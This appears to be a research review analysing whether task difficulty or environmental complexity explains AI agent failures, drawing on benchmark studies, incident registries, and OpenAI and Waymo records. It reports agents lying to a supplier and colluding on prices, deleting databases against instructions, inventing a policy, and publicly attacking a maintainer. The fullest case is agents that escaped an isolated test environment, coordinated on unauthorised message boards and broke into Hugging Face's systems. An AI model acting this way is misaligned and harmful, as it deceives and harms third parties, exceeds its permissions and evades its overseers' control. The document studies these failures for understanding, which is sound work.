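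A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out, and it can hide harm to others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor and was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Such behavior may make an agent look more capable on the benchmark, but it could expose a real-world owner to legal action.

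### A simple goal in an unreliable world

The vending simulation has many complications at once, so it can't show which ones matter. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a much simpler game whose complications can be turned on and off. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Hazards spread, the rules of movement change every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another square every 50. After 100 steps its abilities change too. For example, moving might become less reliable, or looking around might carry a larger penalty.

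With all the complications on, five models played 50 games on each size of grid.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are low for such a simple goal, but the table includes no games without complications, so we can't tell how much the complications lowered them. The table compares grid sizes under similar conditions, which is closer to a test of task difficulty. All the models did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, although most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance.

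Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested some complications one at a time, and several seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another square every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps freed it from places where it was stuck. But the researchers ran only five games per setting, so one lucky game could raise a model's success rate by 20 percentage points.

Agents also tended to succeed more often on maps with more hidden squares, and the researchers suggest that these squares prompted agents to explore more carefully. A simpler explanation may be that more hidden squares provide more key fragments, since the standard map has only two of the three fragments in plain view and a hidden square can contain one.

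The researchers also used nine features of each game to predict whether an agent would win. Greater distance to the door and faster-spreading hazards tended to predict failure, which fits the weaker claim that difficulty and environment both matter. But the predictions were right only about 60% of the time. In the games in the table, always predicting a loss for the four stronger models would have been right 63.5% of the time.

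### Tools that stop working

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. Agents answer questions about a retail business by finding and combining some of 1,665 tools. To look up a refund, for example, an agent might use a customer's ID to get an order number, use that to find the return request, and then find the refund. Every task needs at least five tool calls.

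Before each run, the researchers disabled some of the tools that led to the answer but always left at least one route to it. The agent discovered the problem only when it searched for a tool and found a faulty replacement. GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly with nothing disabled and about 30% when only one route remained, a roughly 2.5-fold increase in its odds of failure. Telling agents to keep trying after a wrong answer usually recovered less than five percentage points of accuracy.

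Faults that produced no error message did the most damage. A broken tool might return "tuna" as the status of a refund, and GPT-5.4 used a false value like this in a later step 55.9% of the time. Agents never used an error message this way. The damage a fault does therefore depends partly on whether the environment makes it visible.

When the only remaining route was the longest one, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4%. Accuracy also fell more steeply with task length when tools were disabled. Broken tools and longer tasks therefore seem to be a particularly bad combination, as the joint claim predicts. But disabling a short route often makes the task longer, so this is not a clean test of whether the two effects reinforce each other.

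Agents struggled even when nothing was disabled. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 86% of single-tool questions correctly but completed none of the 327 full tasks. If each full task were just five to nine of these easy steps in a row, the model should have completed between a quarter and a half of them. But a full task doesn't name the intermediate steps, so the agent has to plan them, which makes the task itself harder. Changes to the environment can't explain this added difficulty.

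Missing information wasn't the main problem for stronger models either. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures with nothing disabled, the model made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Across the four models Liu and colleagues examined, 78% of the useless calls in failed runs came when the agent had already found a useful tool.

### When the clock keeps running

In the original Vending-Bench, time moves forward only when the agent acts, and the day's news arrives in one batch each morning (*ARE*, 2025). An agent can therefore think for any length of time without missing anything. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. Its agents use simulated phone apps, such as email, shopping and taxis, while messages arrive and time keeps passing.

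In one task, the agent has to message colleagues about who will order a taxi, then order it if nobody replies within three minutes. Thinking longer made GPT-5 better at most kinds of task but worse at ones like this.

| GPT-5's level of thinking | Carrying out a series of actions | Adapting to new events | Acting on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
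| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed tasks without counting the time a model took to respond. The success rate of GPT-5 with a high level of thinking rose from 0% to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Because the tasks and models were the same, this is strong evidence that time pressure can make agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete. However, faster computers could solve much of this problem without making the models better at planning. Response time also explains only part of the failures, since both models still failed most of the tasks when it wasn't counted.

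The columns of the table are harder to compare with one another. GPT-5 scored 28.8 percentage points lower on adapting to new events than on carrying out a series of actions, but the tasks were different, and some of the gap may be due to their difficulty. For a closer comparison, Froger and colleagues added irrelevant messages and random tool failures to 160 of their 800 tasks. GPT-5 completed 35.4% of the altered tasks, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five original groups of tasks. If the 160 tasks were typical, the disturbances lowered its success by about 13 points. All these models date from 2025, so the effect may well differ in size now.

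### Changing the environment and leaving the agent alone

If the environment causes failures, improving it should prevent them. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aegis* on five kinds of work: airline bookings, shop orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. They studied 142 failed attempts by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, which together contained 3,656 exchanges between the agents and their tools, and marked the first step that went wrong in each attempt. They then changed what the tools did and returned, without changing the models, their instructions or the tasks.

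The last column gives GPT-4.1's failures before and after the changes on 150 tasks.

| Type of failure | Example | Change to the tools | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not finding the information | Reading only the first page of a patient's records | Show how many records there are in total | 13 → 2 |
| Losing track of its position | Running a command in the wrong folder | Confirm the current folder and list its contents | 3 → 1 |
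| Mishandling results | Getting an average wrong | Return sorted lists and finished calculations | 14 → 6 |
| Breaking the rules | Changing a booking that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change | Block forbidden changes and mark which bookings can change | 4 → 4 |
| Ignoring the user's instructions | Writing its own text in a file instead of the user's | None | 7 → 11 |
| Running out of turns or tokens | Copying hundreds of records into the next request | Carry out the likely next step automatically | 12 → 8 |
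| **All failures** | | | **53 → 32** |

The changes raised GPT-4.1's success rate on these tasks from about 65% to 79%. Across all three models, the average gain ranged from 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the kind of work. The gain of 11.8 points on these tasks is probably too optimistic, because Song and colleagues designed the changes around failures on the same tasks. On 100 tasks they had set aside, the gain was 7.0 points.

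The changes also exposed new failures. Agents stopped missing patients' records, for example, but in four cases they then read so much that they ran out of tokens. More agents also ignored the user's instructions, because more got far enough in the task to make that mistake. Counting only the first mistake in a run can therefore overstate the value of fixing it, because the agent may make another one later.

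Song and colleagues also checked whether the failed steps were hard in themselves. When they gave the model only the numbers it had failed to average during a task, it consistently averaged them correctly. They attribute the failures to distraction from the other material in front of the agent. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent's surroundings can make it fail at an easy step.

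But not all of the improvement is an effect of the environment. Showing an agent which folder it is in removes hidden information, and this kind of change had the clearest success, cutting the first two types of failure from 16 to 3. A tool that calculates the average also makes the task easier, because it does part of the agent's job. The researchers also limited each attempt to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens. Raising those limits alone might have prevented some of the 12 failures in which the agent ran out of turns or tokens.

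Song and colleagues compare their gains with the two or three points that o3 gained over its predecessor, o1, on customer-service tasks. That comparison is now dated because the best models complete nearly all the phone-support tasks in τ²-bench. But better tools could still help a company that can't wait for the next model or afford the best one. The tools also lowered the cost of running GPT-4.1 by 17% on average, although the medical work became more expensive because the agents read more.

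### Is a broken tool part of a complex environment?

Agents sometimes fail even when they plan the right steps. In *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 374 tasks based on questions people had posted online, mostly in Chinese. The best agent, Manus, completed 35% of them, compared with 69% for people. In some of the failures, the agent had planned the right steps, but a website had shut down or a tool couldn't read an audio or video file. In others, the agent couldn't find the right page on a working but unfamiliar government website.

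Li and colleagues give one figure for how often unstable software caused failures, 11.76% for AWorld, which completed 15.5% of the tasks. They describe this figure both as a share of all tasks and as a share of failures. The first reading is probably correct, because 44 of the 374 tasks is 11.76%. Even if AWorld had completed all 44, its success rate would have been only about 27%. Unstable software was a real problem, but it can't explain most of the gap between AWorld and people.

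Such failures support the environmental explanation only if the agent could still have succeeded. If the only website with the answer is down, any agent or person will fail. That is an ordinary engineering fault and doesn't show how well agents handle complexity. In PlanBench-XL, another route always remained open, so an agent that didn't notice the fault or find that route failed to deal with hidden information, which is part of environmental complexity.

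How easily an engineer could fix a problem is a poor test of whether it counts as environmental complexity. The medical tool in Song and colleagues' study was designed to return only some of a patient's records, and a short message was enough to stop agents from being misled. The missing records were still hidden information until someone added that message.

Researchers could separate the two by giving a skilled person the same broken tools and seeing whether they can finish the task. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't do this, because the people in their study rarely had to deal with unstable tools. If researchers can't run such a test, they can at least report results with and without the tasks nobody could have completed. Including those tasks could exaggerate the effects of both task difficulty and the environment, because longer tasks use more tools and are more likely to run into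 a broken one.

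## What do incident reports and usage records show about where deployed agents fail?

Agents have done serious damage while doing easy tasks for a single user, often by deleting something that nobody could restore. Public incident reports show that this happens, but not how often, because they omit runs in which an agent did similar work without trouble. OpenAI and Waymo have published failures alongside the total amount of work done. Neither task difficulty nor environmental complexity alone explains the failures in their records.

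### Harm without an attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged reports of the same event. The registry normally doesn't count a researcher's successful attack on a live product as realised harm, because it harms no real party.

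| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack by a real adversary | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **All** | **487** | **184** |

Nearly half of the harmful events happened without an attacker, but 44 of those 92 events involved physical machines that don't run on generative AI. Among the 81 events in which a generative agent took the harmful action itself, 34 had no attacker.

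The registry can't show whether task difficulty or the environment caused these failures. It doesn't record how hard the task was, and its sources rarely show whether anyone could have reversed the agent's action. The sources never had enough detail for Kumar and colleagues to record which tools the agent could use.

### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

Among the 336 events in which a generative agent acted, the share with realised harm rises steeply with the agent's autonomy. It is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important steps, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These shares alone don't establish that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous.

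The groups entered the registry in different ways, though. In this table, "field events" are real attacks, as well as failures that involved no attacker, while "findings" are responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

| Autonomy | Records | Field events as a share of records | Field events with harm | Findings with harm | All records with harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
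| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

Most records about assistants come from security researchers who reported a weakness before it caused harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents come from field events, which usually involve harm whatever the agent's level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted each autonomy group to have the same mix of sources as the whole registry, the shares of records involving harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

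This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because a fully autonomous agent may well do harm more often per run, and the registry doesn't record the number of runs. Comparing only field events can't show whether autonomy increases harm either, because a mistake that hurts nobody is much less likely to become public.

The overall share of harmful events also depends on which sources the records come from. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Because the share changes this much with the choice of sources, it can't measure how dangerous agents are.

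### Doing more than the user asked

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, examines what went wrong between agents and people in a larger collection of incidents. It selects 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorts them into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents belonging to several. In about two-thirds of the incidents, autonomy was low, meaning that a person took part at each step. Many of those involve chatbots that don't act through tools.

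These are six of the 12 kinds:

| Failure | Incidents | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeds what the user delegated | 261 | 38% | 38% |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 41% | 17% |
| An error goes unnoticed until it has spread | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 10% | 15% |
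| Users see the problem but have no time to stop it | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| The agent uses old permissions for a new purpose | 44 | 4% | 12% |

The most common failure, exceeding what the user delegated, makes up the same share at both levels of autonomy, but its consequences can differ greatly. When a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

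Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task if its configuration changes, meaning its permissions, its approval points and how much it does between approvals. They point out that if Operator had only been able to search, the journalist would have received a list of eggs. The configuration therefore seems to affect whether a mistake does harm more than whether the agent makes one.

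This is a plausible inference from the incidents, not a measured effect. The cases differ in model, task and configuration at once, and those with high autonomy mostly come from later years. The collection is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 repository entries their search had not selected, 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those that met the criteria.

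None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for people with conflicting interests, most likely because few companies have deployed agents this way. The lack of incidents is therefore not evidence that such deployments are safe. Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another in this kind of arrangement when their instructions called for incompatible versions of the same software.

### One failure and several missed safeguards

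In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) gathered the smallest of the three collections, 62 incidents, and identified which of four layers of control had failed in each. They expected a substantial share to fall mainly under the layers for groups of agents or human oversight, but only nine did.

| Layer | Main layer | Involved at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The individual agent | 84% | 85% |
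| Groups of agents | 11% | 27% |
| Human oversight | 3% | 69% |
| Operations, such as monitoring and rollback | 2% | 79% |

Telukunta and colleagues' counting rule explains most of this result. They assigned each incident to the first layer that could have stopped it, starting with the individual agent. If an agent deletes a database while its supervisor ignores an alarm, the incident counts against the individual agent, because narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. They acknowledge that the rule favours the first layer, and 82% of the incidents also involved at least one other layer.

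The 84% is therefore not evidence against the environmental explanation. The most common failures at the individual-agent layer included data leaks and money transfers caused by instructions that attackers had planted in what the agent read. Those attackers were part of the environment, even though a better-protected agent might have resisted them.

The shares are also uncertain because a language model did the initial sorting. Agreement was high when the same model sorted the incidents again with a differently worded prompt (0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement fell to 0.64 when a model from another company sorted them, mostly because the two models disagreed about which incidents to include.

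### Six incidents compared

We can at least compare individual incidents by how hard the task was and who else was involved. The reports don't say how long a skilled person would need for the task, so the difficulty levels in the rows below are rough judgements. The columns count parties whose actions affected the outcome, not everyone who suffered from it.

| | Only the user | Other parties too |
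| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy task** | Replit's coding agent deletes a company's live database; Claude Cowork deletes family photographs | Cursor's support bot invents a company policy |
| **Moderate task** | Amazon's Kiro interrupts a cloud service | A coding agent publishes an attack on a volunteer |
| **Hard task** | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |

The empty cell doesn't mean that agents succeed at hard tasks for a single user, since failures of that kind seldom become public.

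Two of the six incidents involved only one user and an easy task. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the founder's production database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. Claude Cowork was tidying a computer desktop when a folder with about 15 years of photographs disappeared, and the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing.

Wang and colleagues describe similar cases. On a routine job, a Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion. Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files.

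These incidents are evidence against an environmental explanation based only on other parties. They fit a broader version better, because the agents could take irreversible actions and, in the PocketOS case, hidden information increased the danger. They also show that a task that is easy for a skilled person can still go badly wrong, though broad permissions may explain the harm better than difficulty or the environment.

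The facts of the Kiro incident are in dispute. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames user error. It says a misconfigured role caused the problem, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Wang and colleagues repeat the Financial Times's claim of a second such outage, which Amazon calls entirely false.

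An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. This is compatible with the newspaper's account, since an agent can delete an environment only if someone gives it access. Amazon is right that a person could have misused the same role. But if the newspaper's account is correct, the permissions don't explain why the agent chose such a drastic way to fix a bug.

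Other people played a larger part in the next two incidents. Cursor's support bot, which signed its messages "Sam", told customers that a policy allowing only one device had caused a login fault. The policy didn't exist, but the customers had reason to trust the company's own support channel, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. In the other incident, a volunteer who maintained an open-source project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

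The post about the maintainer is the clearest example of another party's action leading to a failure, since it followed his refusal and had nothing to do with writing code. But we can't rule out that the agent's instructions encouraged such a response. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that public databases usually lack the logs and system documentation that could settle such questions, because companies report voluntarily and may consider the material sensitive.

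In one of their examples, a support agent normally gives good advice based on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on requests prevents it from reading that history. A customer who complained would probably describe an incompetent agent, which would mislead us because the fault was in a tool.

### Agents that got stuck and found one another

The Hugging Face incident is unusual because the developer, OpenAI, has published a detailed account. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. While looking for help with their test tasks, the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts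 AI models and datasets.

The agents also exchanged messages, which OpenAI had not intended. METR (2026) and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI had shut down an earlier board and believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but two days later the agents had created another.

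The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that the agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, so the complex environment, with its hundreds of parties, may not be the main cause of this failure. OpenAI's account of earlier events supports the foundation's conclusion. In May, one agent had a training task that depended on a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking whether another agent had the file.

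If so, difficult or impossible tasks helped create the complex environment. A researcher who counted the parties at the end would find hundreds, even though OpenAI designed each run for only one agent. Using that count as E in the first section's formula would attribute some of the effect of difficulty to the environment. A fair test therefore has to measure the environment before the agent starts work.

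Contact with other agents probably made the misbehavior worse. Some agents shared methods that others then used, and at least one cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Cheating spread in a similar way in Vaid's experiments. But the Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that joined may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave.

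The incident fits the joint claim that difficulty and environment reinforce each other. It can't confirm that claim, because we don't know what the same agents would have done with easy tasks and the same opportunities to communicate. It is also weak evidence about ordinary deployment, because OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products and never intended to release the model responsible for most of the activity.

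### Why a count of incidents isn't a risk

To calculate a risk, we need a denominator, the number of runs, miles or deployments in which a failure could have occurred. The number of public reports depends on this and three other quantities:

reports = runs × failure rate × share of failures that do harm × share of harmful failures that become public

Suppose agents do far more work for single users than work that involves other parties. With these invented figures, the safer kind of work produces more reports:

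| | Work for one user | Work with other parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Failures that do harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful failures that become public | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Public reports | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of harm per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A run that involves other parties is 50 times as likely to do harm as a run for one user, but someone who saw only the reports would think that runs for one user were twice as dangerous. The deleted databases and photographs are therefore compatible with other parties having a large effect on risk.

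Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Telukunta and colleagues found 37 incidents from 2025 but only 11 from the first seven months of 2026. Agents may have become safer, the public record may lag behind events, or journalists may have lost interest in ordinary mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also enter each attack as one record, whether it targeted one person or thousands, so their count doesn't reflect the size of incidents.

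A single well-documented incident can still refute a general claim, such as the idea that an agent is safe if its task is easy and nobody else is involved. Incidents can also help identify failures worth testing for, such as those that happen without an attacker, which some security benchmarks leave out.

### OpenAI's record of research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for research work that its staff hand to agents. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human help. The estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), improved greatly during the year:

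| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks that would take a person longer failed more often. Each doubling of that time multiplied the odds of failure by about 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October. METR's benchmark showed a similar pattern, so task difficulty evidently matters in real work too. This counts against the strong claim.

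The kind of work made a bigger difference. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The odds of failure were about 11 times as high for the serving tasks. If length were the only cause, the serving tasks would have to take people roughly 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks based on the October figures, or about 17 times as long using the steeper slope from the METR example.

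Length probably doesn't fully explain the results, but the environment isn't an obvious explanation either. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, even though a run keeps changing while the agent watches it. Perhaps monitoring mostly required them to recognise a problem and report it, while serving code required many correct decisions in a row. Change during a task may do little harm if the agent doesn't have to revise a complicated plan.

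OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to delegate. They may give agents only the serving tasks that look manageable, in which case 25% is too optimistic for serving work in general. They may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. Naam compared OpenAI's data with METR's horizons and found that the gap between them was growing. He blames messiness, which could explain part of that growth, but so could more ambitious delegation.

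Unlike the incident collections, OpenAI's record can be used to calculate a failure rate, but it measures whether agents finish their work, not whether they cause harm. An agent that needs help with serving code may take up an hour of a researcher's time, while one that finishes the job could still introduce a serious fault.

### Waymo's record by miles driven

Crash data for Waymo's driverless cars measure actual harm relative to miles driven. The cars aren't general-purpose agents like those in the other examples, but they work among many parties and can't undo a collision. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis, which found that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

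AI systems don't always fail in complex environments. Waymo's cars drive on city streets among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, all with goals of their own. Their record shows that a system designed for one complex environment can become safer than people in it, at least by this measure.

Waymo's cars had more trouble on freeways, which sound simpler because they normally have no pedestrians or traffic lights. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them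 in California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Whether the usual rules still applied might have predicted this failure better than the number of parties, which would have been a poor guide. A closure changes the layout of a familiar road, and police officers can overrule its signs. This supports a narrower environmental explanation, in which unusual changes matter more than how busy the setting is.

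Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't affect its injury record. They could still indicate a serious risk, because people work in construction zones and a car that enters one could easily hit somebody.

Miles are also the wrong denominator for this problem. To measure how well the cars handle closures, we would need to know how many they encountered. Five cars driving into closures over the 270 million miles would mean a failure rate of 0.5% if the fleet had encountered 1,000 closures, but 10% if it had encountered only 50.

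## Is the environment the cause, or does it stand in for something else?

Complex environments usually give an agent less feedback, resemble its training less and leave more unstated. Any of these differences could cause failures that we then blame on complexity, and so could broad permissions or long chains of steps. Results from 2026 count against the simplest forms of some of these five explanations, but nobody has run the experiments needed to separate them properly.

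The environment can still matter even if an explanation of this kind is right. If an agent fails with customers because they don't report whether a repair worked, the customers are still the cause, and the missing feedback is how they cause the failure. But if agents fail with customers only because developers gave them little practice at it, the cause is the training, and the agents would do just as badly at any other task they hadn't practised. A company can treat customers as a warning sign of failure in both cases, but to prevent failures it has to know which case it is in.

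### Missing feedback

An agent that can test its work can make many mistakes and still succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and a checker rejects every wrong one, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Without a checker, the agent has 300 answers, about three of them correct, and may have no good way to tell which are correct.

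If this explanation is right, agents should do well where they can check their work quickly and badly where they can't, however busy or quiet the environment is. METR's judgement tasks fit this prediction, since models did poorly on them even without an opponent. Chess fits too, because a chess program faces an opponent but has the exact rules and can try out moves before choosing one. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that a time horizon based on chess would have been hours or days for the computers of the early 1990s. An opponent alone evidently doesn't make a machine fail, at least not one built for a single game.

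Feedback has limits, though. A checker can only identify a good attempt, so more attempts won't help if p, the chance that each one succeeds, is zero. Agents may also learn little from the results they get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of whether models improve with experience at a complex board game, and they seem to struggle.

### Distance from training

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, and probably much less on running shops or calming customers. If this difference in training explains where agents fail, agents will fail in any unfamiliar environment, simple or complex, and will stop having trouble in a complex one once developers train them for it.

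*Found in Conversation* supports this view, because training largely removed models' difficulty with requests that arrive in pieces. METR's results may also partly reflect models' familiarity with the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of METR's tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills.

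This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. We can call a task familiar if the agent succeeds and unfamiliar if it fails. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training contained, so they can't easily check. To test the explanation, researchers have to estimate how familiar each task is before they see how the agents did.

### Broad permissions and actions that cannot be undone

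Agents might make mistakes at the same rate everywhere but do serious harm only where they can delete data, make payments or publish content. If so, narrower permissions should reduce harm without changing how often agents attempt something harmful.

This explains well why agents deleted databases and photographs while working for a single user. It also overlaps with the environmental explanation, because irreversible actions are one of the six parts of environmental complexity.

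Broad permissions are a poor explanation of why agents fail to finish their work. In Sierra's phone-support experiment, GPT-4.1 had fewer permissions in the version where it failed more, because only the customer could operate the phone.

### Errors that compound

A long task can defeat an agent that is good at every step of it. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the task is

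p^n

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. Raising the per-step success rate to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task to 90%. The number of steps should therefore predict failure, regardless of who else is involved.

Compounding errors could account for some apparent effects of the environment, because working with other people adds steps. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 52% to 34% when it had to guide a customer. Fourteen extra exchanges, each with a 97% chance of going well, would be enough to produce that drop.

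But the formula treats every error as fatal, and agents can notice errors and repair them. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

This table shows the result when an agent makes an error on 1% of steps.

| Errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
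| None | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. The task largely determines the number of steps, n, but the environment strongly affects the share of errors the agent repairs, r. An agent can't reverse a payment that the bank has already sent, or correct a false value that it has no reason to doubt. In PlanBench-XL, tools that silently returned wrong answers did more damage than tools that returned an error message. The environment therefore partly determines how much errors compound, so the two explanations overlap.

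The software around a model can also affect its score. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on an interactive version of ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from view. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the same puzzles. A researcher who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the environment for failures caused by lost memory.

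### Instructions that leave much unsaid

People leave a lot out of their requests because a colleague would already know it. Epoch AI uses email as an example. A model can write a fluent reply to someone offering a job, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need the details of what the two people had agreed.

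On this view, an agent should cope with many parties if someone writes out everything it needs to know, and fail even in a simple setting if nobody does. The best support comes from the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, where adding three instructions prevented most of the failures, even though the agents still shared a full calendar and each often had only part of the facts.

Results from office work suggest the same, though less clearly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. This work requires a model to gather context. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They probably missed some of the other 35% because they lacked context, but they may have missed some just because they designed or planned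 poorly.

Open-ended goals and hidden information are both parts of environmental complexity, so this explanation is a narrower version of the environmental one. If it is right, adding people to a task makes agents more likely to fail mainly because each person brings wishes and knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Very hard problems in very simple environments

In September 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous math questions that each carry a $1 million prize) and a few other problems. A group of 10,000 agents solved one of the six that remained by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations can sometimes "blow up" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to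 how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

Difficulty alone doesn't explain where AI fails, because AI that mishandles clinic bookings has also solved problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. Those problems were about as hard as any, but the AI worked on them in very simple environments, where a wrong proof does no damage.

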